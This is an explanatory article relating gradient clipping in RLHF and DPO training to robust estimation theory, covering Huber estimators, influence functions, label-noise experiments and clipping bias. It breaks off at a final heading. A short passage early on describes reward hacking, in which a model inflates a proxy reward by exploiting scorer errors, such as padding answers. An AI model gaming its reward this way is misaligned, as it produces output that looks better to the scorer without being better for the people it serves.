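# Gradient clipping in preference fine-tuning, examined with robust estimation theory

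## What are gradient clipping, preference fine-tuning and robust estimation?

Gradient clipping shortens a gradient during neural network training whenever its length exceeds a set limit. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly improves the training objective, and its length helps determine the size of the next step. Occasionally one example or batch produces a gradient far longer than the rest. Clipping limits the resulting step, which could otherwise undo much of what the model has learned.

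Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluently learns which responses people prefer. Its data come from annotators and automatic scorers, and both make errors, so some of the data are wrong.

Robust estimation is the part of statistics that deals with data of this kind. Peter Huber and Frank Hampel laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, defines the field as "the stability theory of statistical procedures". Several of its classical estimators limit the influence of any single observation, and gradient clipping similarly limits the influence of a single training example. We can therefore ask of a training rule, as of an estimator, how far one bad observation can move the result and what share of bad observations ruins it.

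### Two ways to train on preferences

Both of the main training routes start from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that the annotator preferred. To get from labels to something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y), and it makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

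P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The probability is 50% when their rewards are equal, 73% when the reward of y⁺ is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. The model allows for some disagreement, so even with a difference of 3, about one label in twenty favors the response with the lower reward.

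The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still describes as the dominant approach. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good sample responses. They then train a second network, the reward model, to minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the preference pairs, which teaches it to score preferred responses higher. In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the scores up. The objective of that stage is

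maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the stage began. The KL divergence measures how far the first model's distribution over responses has moved from the second's, and β sets the price of moving.

The penalty matters because the reward model is imperfect. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that nobody can observe the reward that people's judgements really reflect, so a learned model serves as its proxy. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality that this score should measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching rise in true reward. An exploit is a kind of response that the proxy reward overrates, such as a padded answer when the reward model scores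 long answers too generously. According to *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), the model hardly departs from its starting point if β is too high, but drifts far away if β is too low, which leads to reward hacking.

Policy-gradient algorithms carry out this last stage. For each sampled response, they compute an advantage A, which is the response's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of all responses to the same prompt. The response contributes A · ∇log π(y|x) to the gradient, where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. This term pushes the model toward the response when A is positive and away from it when A is negative, in proportion to the size of A.

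Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) with a short piece of algebra. The penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference of their rewards. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model and its reference copy:

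loss = −log σ(m)

m = β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]

The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the response labeled as preferred, relative to that of the rejected one. It starts at zero because the model in training starts as a copy of the reference model, and it is negative when training has lowered that relative probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The margin is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, so even a small margin can correspond to a large change in probabilities.

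The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.02 at a margin of 4 and 0.98 at a margin of −4. Pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking therefore get the most weight, and once the model has learned the general pattern in the data, these often include mislabelled pairs. The weight can't exceed 1, which limits one part of each pair's influence on the step even without clipping.

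The routes also differ in where their observations come from. The online RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that policy-gradient algorithms generate new responses during training, whereas DPO does not. A wrong label in a DPO dataset therefore remains throughout training. In policy-gradient training, the mix of ordinary responses and exploits can change as the model learns, because it trains on its own responses.

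### Five places to set a limit

A response changes the parameters through several intermediate quantities, and engineers can limit each of them. In policy-gradient training, the first is the reward, r. A cap replaces r with the smaller of r and some limit c before the algorithm computes the baseline, so it also changes the baseline. The next quantity is the advantage, A, which is the reward minus the baseline. The algorithm can then restrict A to the range from −c to c.

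A third limit applies to the probability ratio. Policy-gradient algorithms often take several steps on one batch of responses, during which the model drifts from the version that generated them. The ratio divides a response's probability under the current model by its probability under that earlier version. Ratio clipping, used in proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its relatives, stops an update once the ratio has moved too far, for example above 1.2 when the advantage is positive or below 0.8 when it is negative. The rule does not depend on the size of the reward. The ratio is exactly 1 at the start of every batch, so ratio clipping does not reduce the effect of a reward of 200 on the first step.

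The other two limits act on the gradient itself. Per-example clipping shortens each example's gradient g to length c if it is longer, by multiplying it by min(1, c/‖g‖), and then averages the results. Batch clipping averages the gradients first and then shortens the average in the same way.

Gradient clipping can mean batch clipping, which clips the average gradient, or per-example clipping, which clips each gradient before averaging. The order makes a large difference. In a made-up batch of ten examples for a model with two parameters, nine gradients have length 1 and point east, while the tenth has length 100 and points north. Their average has a length of about 10 and points almost due north. Batch clipping at length 1 shortens this average but keeps its direction, so one extreme example still largely determines the step's direction. Per-example clipping at length 1 produces an average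 of 0.9 east and 0.1 north, close to the direction of the other nine gradients.

Only the two gradient limits are available in standard DPO, because it computes no separate reward score or advantage and doesn't clip a ratio.

### How statisticians measure robustness

Robust estimation began with a simpler task than training a model, namely finding the centre of a set of numbers. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, which appeared in 1964, Huber supposed that most observations come from a well-behaved distribution and the rest from somewhere else. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, writes this contamination model as

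F = (1 − ε) F₀ + ε H

where F₀ is the distribution of interest, ε is the contaminated share and H can be any distribution at all. The ordinary mean copes badly with it. If F₀ has a mean of zero, the mean of F is ε times the mean of H, so 1% of contamination at a value of 1,000 shifts the answer by 10. A harsher version of the model, which Bartl, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces*, adopt, lets an adversary corrupt a share ε of the actual sample, choosing which observations to replace and with what.

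Hampel estimates that gross errors make up 1% to 10% of routine scientific data, and the contaminated share of preference data may be higher. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is inconsistent. The paper also uses Huber's model, but restricts H to preference pairs with flipped labels. This is much narrower than Huber's original model, which allows H to be any distribution, so a guarantee against flipped labels may not hold for other kinds of error.

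Huber's remedy was a family of estimators called M-estimators. An M-estimator is the value T that minimises a sum of losses, Σρ(xᵢ − T). It can usually be found by solving Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where the psi function ψ is the derivative of the loss ρ. The psi function gives the pull of an observation at a given distance from the estimate, and at the solution these pulls cancel out. A neural network at the minimum of a summed training loss is also an M-estimator, with each example's gradient in place of psi. Clipping those gradients can therefore look like changing the loss, although the two are equivalent only under certain conditions.

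Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as something one can differentiate. His influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes when a small share s of the data moves to a point x:

IF(x) = limit, as s → 0, of [T((1 − s)F + sΔₓ) − T(F)] / s

where Δₓ is the distribution with all its weight at x. For an M-estimator of a centre this works out to ψ(x − T) divided by the average slope of ψ over the data, so the influence function has the same shape as the psi function. The largest absolute value it takes anywhere is the gross-error sensitivity. If that value is finite, a small amount of contamination can cause only a bounded approximate bias, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives the statisticians' name for this property, B-robustness.

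Four estimators cover most cases. *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase* (Koller and Mächler, 2024) gives the formulas for the Huber and Tukey biweight estimators and the usual settings of their limit k. The sensitivities follow from the formula above, for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimator | Psi function at signed distance t from the estimate | Weight, ψ(t)/t | Gross-error sensitivity |
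|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 1 everywhere | infinite |
| Median | −1 below the estimate, +1 above it | 1 divided by the size of t | 1.25 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | t from −k to k; −k or +k beyond | 1 from −k to k; k divided by the size of t beyond | 1.64 |
| Tukey biweight, k = 4.685 | t(1 − t²/k²)² from −k to k; 0 beyond | (1 − t²/k²)² from −k to k; 0 beyond | 1.77 |

A sensitivity of 1.64 means that 1% contamination, placed as harmfully as possible, shifts the estimate by roughly 0.016 standard deviations. The biweight has the highest finite sensitivity in the table, but it is the only one of the four that ignores very distant observations. Its psi function is redescending, meaning that it rises and then falls back to zero, so a bad observation does the most harm at a moderate distance.

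The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. For larger amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean of n observations it is 1/n, since one bad value is enough. (Loh and Hampel instead define it as the largest share that cannot make the estimate arbitrarily wrong, which gives 0 for the mean.) For the median it is one half, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* notes that no estimator of a centre can do better if it shifts by the same amount as the data. Once half of the observations are bad, there is no way to tell from the data alone which half is good.

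The Huber estimator with a fixed k also tolerates bad observations as long as they make up less than half of the data. If four of ten observations are bad, they can pull the estimate with a combined force of at most 4k, and the six good ones can pull back with up to 6k.

An estimator can survive contamination and still be inaccurate. Loh shows that with normal data and 10% contamination, the median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations, and with 25% by 0.43. More data do not remove this error, and Loh also shows that no other estimator in the median's class has a smaller worst-case error.

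### Clipping, trimming and reweighting

The Huber psi function clips each observation's influence on an estimate. The influence grows in proportion to the observation's distance from the estimate up to a threshold k, and stays constant beyond it. The best k depends on the share of bad data, so choosing it requires knowing that share. For normal data with contamination that is symmetric about the centre, Huber found the k that minimises the worst-case variance. Solving the equation in Loh's notes gives about 1.95 standard deviations at 1% contamination, 1.40 at 5% and 1.14 at 10%.

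Trimming discards extreme observations, whereas clipping moves them to a limit. Bartl and colleagues define a trimmed mean as the average of the data left after sorting it and dropping the same number of observations from each end. Reweighting multiplies each observation by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, before averaging. It can be equivalent to clipping. SMAC Group's *Robust Regression Methods* presents the Huber estimator as weighted least squares with weights min(1, c/|r|), where r is an observation's distance from the fitted value. Per-example gradient clipping uses the same factor, with the gradient's length in place of |r|.

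Suppose ten responses to one prompt receive the rewards 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 100. The mean is 10.9, which is far from all ten rewards. The median is 1.05, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The trimmed mean, calculated by dropping the lowest and highest rewards and averaging the other eight, is also 1.05.

The Huber estimate's k is measured in standard deviations, but the outlier inflates the usual standard deviation. Hampel recommends replacing it with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the rewards' distances from their own median. Here it is 0.25. Multiplying by 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation and gives 0.37, so the limit is 1.345 × 0.37, or about 0.5. The nine ordinary rewards all lie within 0.5 of the solution, so each contributes its full difference from T, while the outlier contributes only 0.5. The balance condition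 is (9 − 9T) + 0.5 = 0, so T is 1.06. The biweight, with its limit at about 1.7, gives the outlier no weight and returns 1.00, the mean of the other nine.

If the last reward were 1,000, the mean would rise to 100.9 and the other four estimates would not change.

Deleting outliers before averaging can fail, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation that many rejection rules use to detect it. Hampel warns that the most widely used rejection rule can barely detect one distant outlier among ten observations. For example, the standard deviation of all ten rewards is 31.3, so the reward of 100 lies only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and a rule that rejects values more than three standard deviations away would keep it. The rule would also keep a reward of a million, because no value in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

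The example also shows how limiting rewards differs from limiting advantages. With the mean as baseline, a response with a reward of 1.0 gets an advantage of −9.9, so training strongly discourages it although nothing is wrong with it. Capping the rewards at 5 lowers the baseline to 1.4 and changes that response's advantage to −0.4. Limiting the advantages to ±5 instead leaves the baseline at 10.9 and gives all nine ordinary responses an advantage of exactly −5, which erases the differences among them.

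### The price of robustness on clean data

One drawback of robust estimators is that they lose precision even when every observation is sound. On normal data, the median's variance is about 57% larger than the mean's, so it needs about 57% more observations to be equally precise. The settings of k in the table keep this loss to about 5%. Raising k reduces the loss further but increases sensitivity.

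Robust estimators have another drawback, which does not shrink with more data. The mean, median, trimmed mean and Huber estimate all converge on the same value when the distribution is symmetric, but on different values when it is skewed. For example, if a model succeeds 30% of the time on a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.3, a trimmed mean that drops a tenth from each end is 0.25, and the median is 0. The median stays at 0 even if the model's success rate rises to 45%.

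Liu and Roberts (2026) point out in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* that when a mean defines an optimisation goal, switching to the median may change what the algorithm optimises. This applies to RLHF, because its objective contains an expected reward. For such problems, Liu and Roberts suggest the median of means, which averages observations within groups and then takes the median of the group averages. This method needs a reasonable amount of data. If we split the ten rewards above into five pairs, one pair averages about 50 and the other four each average about 1, so the median of means is again about 1.

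That answer is right if the 100 is a scoring error. If it is a correct score for a rare and excellent response, then 10.9 is the unbiased estimate of the expected reward, and the robust estimates leave out most of that reward. Hampel describes the same problem in surveying, where a point may appear to have moved because of a measurement error or because the ground shifted. Telling the two apart takes repeated measurement or experience, because the numbers look the same in both cases.

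## When does clipping gradients amount to minimising a robust loss?

When least squares estimates a single number, clipping the gradients is the same as replacing the squared loss with Huber's loss. Suppose gradient descent estimates the centre T of some data. An observation x contributes a loss of r²/2, where r = x − T is its residual, and the slope of this loss with respect to r is r itself. Clipping restricts that slope to the range from −k to k. Integrating the clipped slope outward from zero gives the loss that it belongs to:

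ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k

ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k

Huber proposed this loss in 1964. It is a parabola in the middle with a straight line on each side. Gradient descent with clipped slopes therefore converges to the Huber estimate. For the ten rewards above, which range from 0.6 to 100, it converges to 1.06 from any starting point when the clipping limit is 0.5.

With one parameter, a clipped gradient is always the gradient of some loss, because every continuous function of one variable has an integral. This can fail with several parameters. Clipping multiplies the gradient of a loss ℓ by the weight min(1, c/‖∇ℓ‖), and the product is the gradient of another loss only if points with equal ℓ get equal weights. For example, if ℓ = (a² + 4b²)/2, the points (a, b) = (2, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 2, but their gradients have lengths 2 and 4. Clipping at c = 1 gives them weights of 1/2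 and 1/4, so the clipped gradient is not the gradient of any loss. We should expect the same mismatch in a neural network with millions of parameters.

Such a rule can still be an M-estimator in the broader sense. If training converges, it reaches a point where the examples' clipped gradients sum to zero, so the clipped gradient serves as the psi function in that equation even though it is not the gradient of any loss. This requires a fixed dataset, as in DPO. In policy-gradient training, the responses change with the model, so the equation changes too.

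### Clipping a linear classifier

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping is equivalent to minimising a modified loss when a linear classifier is trained on one example at a time. Each example has an input vector x and a label y of +1 or −1. The model computes a score θ·x, and the margin z = y(θ·x) is positive when the model agrees with the label. Training minimises −log σ(z), the same logistic loss that DPO applies to its own margin. The gradient is −σ(−z) · y · x, which lies along x whatever the value of θ. Clipping its length at c therefore limits the slope σ(−z) to c/‖x‖. The corresponding loss follows the logistic curve until the slope reaches c/‖x‖, then continues as a straight line.

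The margin at which the loss becomes linear depends on the norm of the input. Menon and colleagues also analysed a simpler rule, which caps σ(−z) at a fixed τ and leaves x unchanged. They call the resulting loss Huberised because it is a logistic loss made linear on one side. If all inputs have the same norm, this rule is equivalent to ordinary gradient clipping with a rescaled limit.

The paper contains a proof that a Huberised loss does not withstand wrong labels in the worst case. For any τ, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, yet on which flipping each label with the same probability (symmetric label noise) makes the best classifier under the Huberised loss no better than guessing.

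The proof relies on a construction that Long and Servedio published in 2010. It has positive examples at (1, 0) and (1/24, 5/24), two more at (1/24, −1/24), and mirror images of all four as negative examples. The parameters θ = (1, 0) classify everything correctly. If 20% of the labels are flipped, however, the ordinary logistic loss has its minimum near θ = (1.6, 3.2). The first parameter stays small because the flipped copies of (1, 0) would incur a large loss if it grew. The short inputs then have tiny margins, and increasing the second parameter is the most efficient way to raise the margin at (1/24, 5/24). This also pushes the two examples at (1/24, −1/24) to the wrong side. Together with their mirror images, they make up half of the data, so accuracy is 50%. Linearising the loss does not fix this in general, because the loss of a flipped example still grows without limit.

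However, the proposition covers the rule that limits only σ(−z), and the inputs in this dataset differ in length by a factor of 17. If we instead clip the whole gradient of each example at length 0.05, the flipped copies of (1, 0) lose most of their influence, the minimum moves to about θ = (25, 5), and every example ends up on the correct side. This kind of clipping may still fail on other datasets, since its loss also grows without limit.

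### A loss with a ceiling

Menon and colleagues proposed a remedy that clips at an earlier point in the calculation. Write p = σ(z) for the probability that the model assigns to the given label, so that the loss is −log p. Its slope with respect to p is −1/p, which explodes as p approaches zero. Limiting 1/p to some τ above 1 gives the partially Huberised loss:

loss = −log p if p > 1/τ

loss = 1 + log τ − τp if p ≤ 1/τ

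This loss never exceeds 1 + log τ. Below the threshold, its slope with respect to the margin has size τp(1 − p), which approaches zero as the probability the model assigns to the label does. The table gives the size of the slope at four margins, and hence the influence of one example at each.

| Margin z | Logistic loss | Huberised, τ = 0.5 | Partially Huberised, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
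| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The partially Huberised loss is thus redescending, like Tukey's biweight. Under symmetric label noise, the classifier that minimises this loss on clean labels has a loss on noisy labels within a constant of the minimum. The constant depends on τ and is not zero, so the guarantee limits the harm from noise but does not rule it out. The loss also gives little weight to correctly labelled examples that the model gets badly wrong, which can slow learning early in training.

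The 2020 experiments used image classifiers trained on data with up to 60% of the labels flipped. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated them using more than 550 GPU hours. The table shows test accuracy in percent on two standard image datasets, with the original result before the slash and the replication after it.

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with batch clipping at 0.1 | Partially Huberised loss |
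|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.4 / 95.8 | 88.3 / 89.3 | 91.6 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 40.6 / 44.0 | 44.2 / 67.6 | 72.2 / 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 66.6 / 75.4 | 28.8 / 23.5 | 66.2 / 60.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 11.4 / 26.7 | 9.0 / 12.9 | 18.5 / 24.3 |

Mizrahi and colleagues reproduced the advantage of the partially Huberised loss on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where both teams set τ to 10, they found that it trailed the ordinary loss by about 15 percentage points on clean labels and was still behind at 60% noise. They had to raise τ to 50 to match or beat the ordinary loss. Batch clipping did much better on noisy CIFAR-10 than the original paper reported, but it ruined training on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels. Neither batch-clipping result directly tests the theory of Huberised losses, because that theory doesn't cover batch clipping of deep networks. Mizrahi and colleagues also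 found that the original paper had misreported the values of τ in its synthetic experiments. One reported value, which limited σ(−z) to 1, would have had no effect because σ(−z) is always below 1.

Later work applied the limit to another quantity or let it vary. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) limits the length of the vector of scores that the network converts to probabilities. This also bounds the loss, and it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68% to 87% when errors were more likely on some images than on others. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recalculates the limit on 1/p at every step. It fits two bell curves to the examples' losses and treats the one with the higher mean as the wrong labels. It then sets the limit to keep a chosen ratio between the two groups'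 average clipped gradients. This raised accuracy from 44% under a fixed limit to 78% when errors depended on the image, but the gain was less than two percentage points with real annotators' errors. The method assumes that wrong labels have higher losses, which fails for systematic errors that are easy to learn.

Capping the loss does not stop a network from eventually memorising wrong labels either. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) tracked accuracy during training with two other robust losses. It rose quickly, then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise.

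### Unusually long inputs

In linear regression, the gradient for one example is −r · x, with r again the residual. Its length is |r| · ‖x‖, so per-example clipping gives the example a weight of

min(1, c / (|r| · ‖x‖))

The Huber estimator for regression weights each example by min(1, k/|r|), which ignores the input. An example with a modest residual and a very large input therefore keeps its full weight and can pull the fit toward itself, an effect statisticians call leverage. Per-example clipping with c = 10 gives full weight to an example with a residual of 2 and an input of length 1, but reduces the weight to 0.1 if the input has length 50. If the residual is 0.1, the example with the longer input keeps its full weight, so clipping doesn't penalise long inputs that fit well.

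An experiment by Menon and colleagues illustrates the difference. They placed 10,000 ordinary examples on a line, typically about 1 unit from the origin, and added 50 outliers about 200 units away on the wrong side. The parameter that minimised the Huberised loss fell to zero, which makes the classifier useless. At zero, the size of each example's gradient is τ times its distance from the origin, so the outliers' total of 50 × 200 × τ roughly cancels the ordinary examples' total of 10,000 × 1 × τ. If we instead clip each example's whole gradient at 0.1, the outliers contribute at most 5 in total, against several hundred from the ordinary examples.

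Hampel, Krasker and Welsch developed regression estimators with this property in the late 1970s and early 1980s, under the name of bounded-influence regression. The Krasker-Welsch weight is

min(1, a / (|r/s| · √(xᵀA⁻¹x)))

where s estimates the typical size of the residuals and the matrix A describes how the weighted gradients spread in each direction. Per-example clipping is the special case in which s is 1 and A is the identity matrix. The match is therefore close but incomplete. If we record one input in centimetres instead of metres, its values grow a hundredfold and gradient clipping treats different examples as extreme. The Krasker-Welsch estimator adjusts A and keeps the same weights.

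In a neural network, the gradient of the model's output takes the place of x. For DPO, this is the difference between the two log-probability gradients, scaled by β, and σ(−m) takes the place of the residual. The bound on σ(−m) therefore doesn't limit leverage, but per-example clipping does. Software can compute the weights and then run an ordinary training step on the weighted sum of losses, as *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) describes. It must treat the weights as constants within each step and recalculate them at the next.

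### Averaging before clipping

Most large training runs use batch clipping, which does not amount to minimising a robust loss. Menon and colleagues point out that the weight on each example depends on the other examples in the batch, so no fixed change to the loss can reproduce the effect of clipping.

One bad example can set the direction of a batch-clipped step, as in the batch of ten gradients above, and can turn the step against the good examples. Take the gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1) from good examples and (−30, 40) from a bad one. Their average, (−6, 10), has length 11.7. Batch clipping at length 2 turns it into (−1.03, 1.71), which points away from the three good gradients. Per-example clipping at length 2 turns the bad gradient into (−1.2, 1.6) and slightly shortens two of the others, so the average is (1.09, 0.40). Making the bad gradient ten times longer does not change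 this result, but batch clipping then multiplies the average by 0.016 instead of 0.17, so the good gradients contribute almost nothing to the step.

Batch clipping prevents a bad example from causing a huge step, but how much it protects training overall depends on how many batches contain bad examples. If 1% of examples are bad, 47% of batches of 64 contain at least one, and so do 92% of batches of 256. When bad gradients are large enough to dominate a batch, a small share of bad data can determine the direction of most steps.

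Averaging gradients before clipping helps when large gradients cancel out, as *U-Clip* (2023) notes for training spread over several devices. The gradients (10, 1) and (−10, 1) average to (0, 1), which batch clipping at length 2 leaves unchanged. Per-example clipping at the same length shortens both gradients, so their average is only (0, 0.2).

Batch clipping also takes less computation, because it doesn't need the length of every example's gradient, as per-example clipping does (*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, 2021). In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 58.0% without clipping, 58.8% with batch clipping and 64.6% with per-example clipping. Per-example clipping made training about 1.3 times slower than batch clipping. The batch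 limit was so high that it affected only 0.13% of steps, although Nobile and Grohs report that other limits did no better. For the language model GPT-2, the extra computing time of per-example clipping outweighed the gains.

Nobile and Grohs then tried a compromise. Large batches often don't fit in memory, so the software processes them in pieces and adds up the gradients. They clipped each piece's gradient before adding it to the total, which adds almost no overhead. With 64 pieces of 8 text samples each, this lowered GPT-2's final loss only slightly, by 0.006 to 0.009 from about 3.3, on data without deliberate errors. Robustness is a stronger argument for the method, because one bad example can dominate only its own piece's gradient, and so at most 1/64 of the longest possible step.

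### What momentum and Adam change

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. With the common setting of 0.9, a gradient's total effect over time is ten times its immediate effect, so a gradient clipped to length c can move the parameters by up to 10c times the learning rate. If the steps are small, momentum does not change where training settles, because the running average of clipped gradients has mean zero at the same parameter values as the clipped gradients themselves.

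The Adam optimiser also divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. With Adam, clipping mainly keeps an outlier from slowing the learning that follows it. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 100 for one step. Under the default settings, that step is about 3.3 times its usual size, which is about the most any jump can cause. But the jump inflates the running estimate of the gradient's size. Once the jump has faded from the momentum, Adam's steps are about a third of their normal size, and they are still below half after 1,000 steps. Clipping the jump to 2 makes the first step only 1.1 times its usual size and leaves later steps almost unaffected.

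Adam also cancels any constant rescaling of the clipped gradients, so only their relative sizes matter. If every batch exceeds the limit, halving the limit halves every clipped gradient, and Adam's normalisation restores the original step size.

### Clipping bias

Clipping usually changes the average gradient as well as its variability. The difference is the clipping bias:

bias = E[clip(g)] − E[g] = −E[max(0, 1 − c/‖g‖) · g]

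With one parameter, clipping changes the average gradient by the average amount by which gradients fall below −c, minus the average amount by which they exceed c. The two amounts cancel when the gradients are symmetric around zero. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example where they don't. Least squares on the values −3, −3 and 9 should return their mean, which is 1. At that point the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which add up to zero. Clipped at 1, they become 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 1/3, so training moves away from the mean. It stops at −2.5, which is the Huber estimate with k = 1. Whether this shift helps or harms depends on whether the 9 is an error.

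The exponential distribution is smooth and has a long right tail, and its bias under clipping shrinks as the limit rises. When the mean and standard deviation are both 1, clipped least squares settles at 0.84 with a limit of 1, 0.95 with a limit of 2, and 0.99 with a limit of 4. More data would not change these values.

Skewness is not always harmful. Chen and colleagues proved that clipping helps progress when the noise is skewed toward the true gradient, and in their plots from two real datasets, gradients became roughly symmetric soon after training began. They also found that adding random noise to gradients before clipping reduces the bias but increases variability. According to *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023), many other proofs that clipped training converges avoid the bias by assuming a high clipping limit, large batches or symmetric noise.

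### Heavy tails

Recent theory deals with heavy-tailed gradient noise, in which very large values are common enough to make the variance infinite. Most analyses assume that the size of the noise, raised to some power α between 1 and 2, has a finite average. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, made the weaker assumption that the noise exceeds a size u with a probability of at most (s/u)^α, where s is its scale. They showed that a limit c well above the true gradient then keeps the clipping bias below a multiple of s^α/c^(α−1). For α below 2, the average squared error of one clipped gradient is at most a multiple of s^α · c^(2−α). With α = 1.5, doubling the limit cuts the bound on the bias by 29% and raises the bound on the squared error by 41%.

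A fixed limit therefore leaves an error that longer training cannot remove. For every limit, Nekrasova and colleagues constructed a problem where the average gap between the loss under clipped training and the best loss never falls below a level set by the bias. The remedy is to use a higher limit for a longer run. If the limit is proportional to K^(1/α), where K is the number of steps, the error shrinks like K^(−(α−1)/α), apart from logarithmic factors. With α = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many steps. In simulations with skewed noise and up to a million steps, the error levelled off under every fixed limit but kept falling under a growing one.

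Nobile and Grohs obtained the best possible rate for a broad class of problems by giving later examples in each batch higher limits than earlier ones. However, their experiments on real data suggested that a constant limit works better in practice.

These results assume that every gradient, however large, is a valid sample from the distribution of interest, so the clipping limit should rise as data accumulate until the bias disappears. In Huber's contamination model, some observations are errors, and raising the limit gives those errors more influence.

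### Choosing the limit

Huber's constant of 1.345 is calculated for clean, normally distributed data. The variance of an M-estimator, multiplied by the number of observations, approaches the average of ψ² divided by the square of the average slope of ψ. For k = 1.345 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of ψ² is 0.710 and the average slope is 0.821, so the result is 0.710/0.821², or 1.053. The corresponding value for the mean is 1, so the Huber estimator is 95% efficient. The average slope is also the share of observations within the limit, so the estimator clips 18% of the clean data but is only 5% less precise than the mean.

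The constant 1.345 does not carry over to the length of a gradient. If a gradient has a million components, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, its length is about 1,000, and a limit of 1.345 would clip every example. This would lose little precision, because nearly all lengths are close to 1,000 and would shrink by about the same factor. It is more useful to compare each gradient's length with the typical length.

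Lowering the clipping limit c reduces the influence of bad examples but can increase the bias from clipping skewed gradients. If a share ε of examples is bad, they can shift the average clipped gradient by roughly εc. If the good gradients have a finite variance s², the clipping bias is at most about s²/c. The sum of these two terms is smallest at c = s/√ε, which is 10 standard deviations for 1% of bad data and about 3 for 10%. Huber's limits for the same shares, 1.95 and 1.14 standard deviations, are much lower because he assumed symmetric data, for which clipping causes no bias.

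All of these rules need an estimate of gradient scale, which changes during training, so a fixed limit that clips a fifth of examples at the start may clip almost none later. An outlier inflates the mean length just as it inflates a standard deviation, so the median is a safer estimate. If nine gradients in a batch have length 1 and the tenth has length 50, a limit of twice the mean shortens the outlier only to 11.8, while a limit of twice the median shortens it to 2.

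Quantile limits clip a chosen share of per-example gradients, such as the longest 10%, and adjust as gradients shrink. Chen and colleagues mention a rule of this type, which Thakkar and colleagues proposed in 2019. The rule works only if the chosen share exceeds the share of bad examples. If a fifth of the gradients are bad and have length 50, the 90th percentile is also 50, so the rule clips nothing. The median length remains usable until half the gradients are bad. Developers who set reward limits from running statistics have to make the same choice of estimate.

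## How far can one wrong preference label move a directly optimised model?

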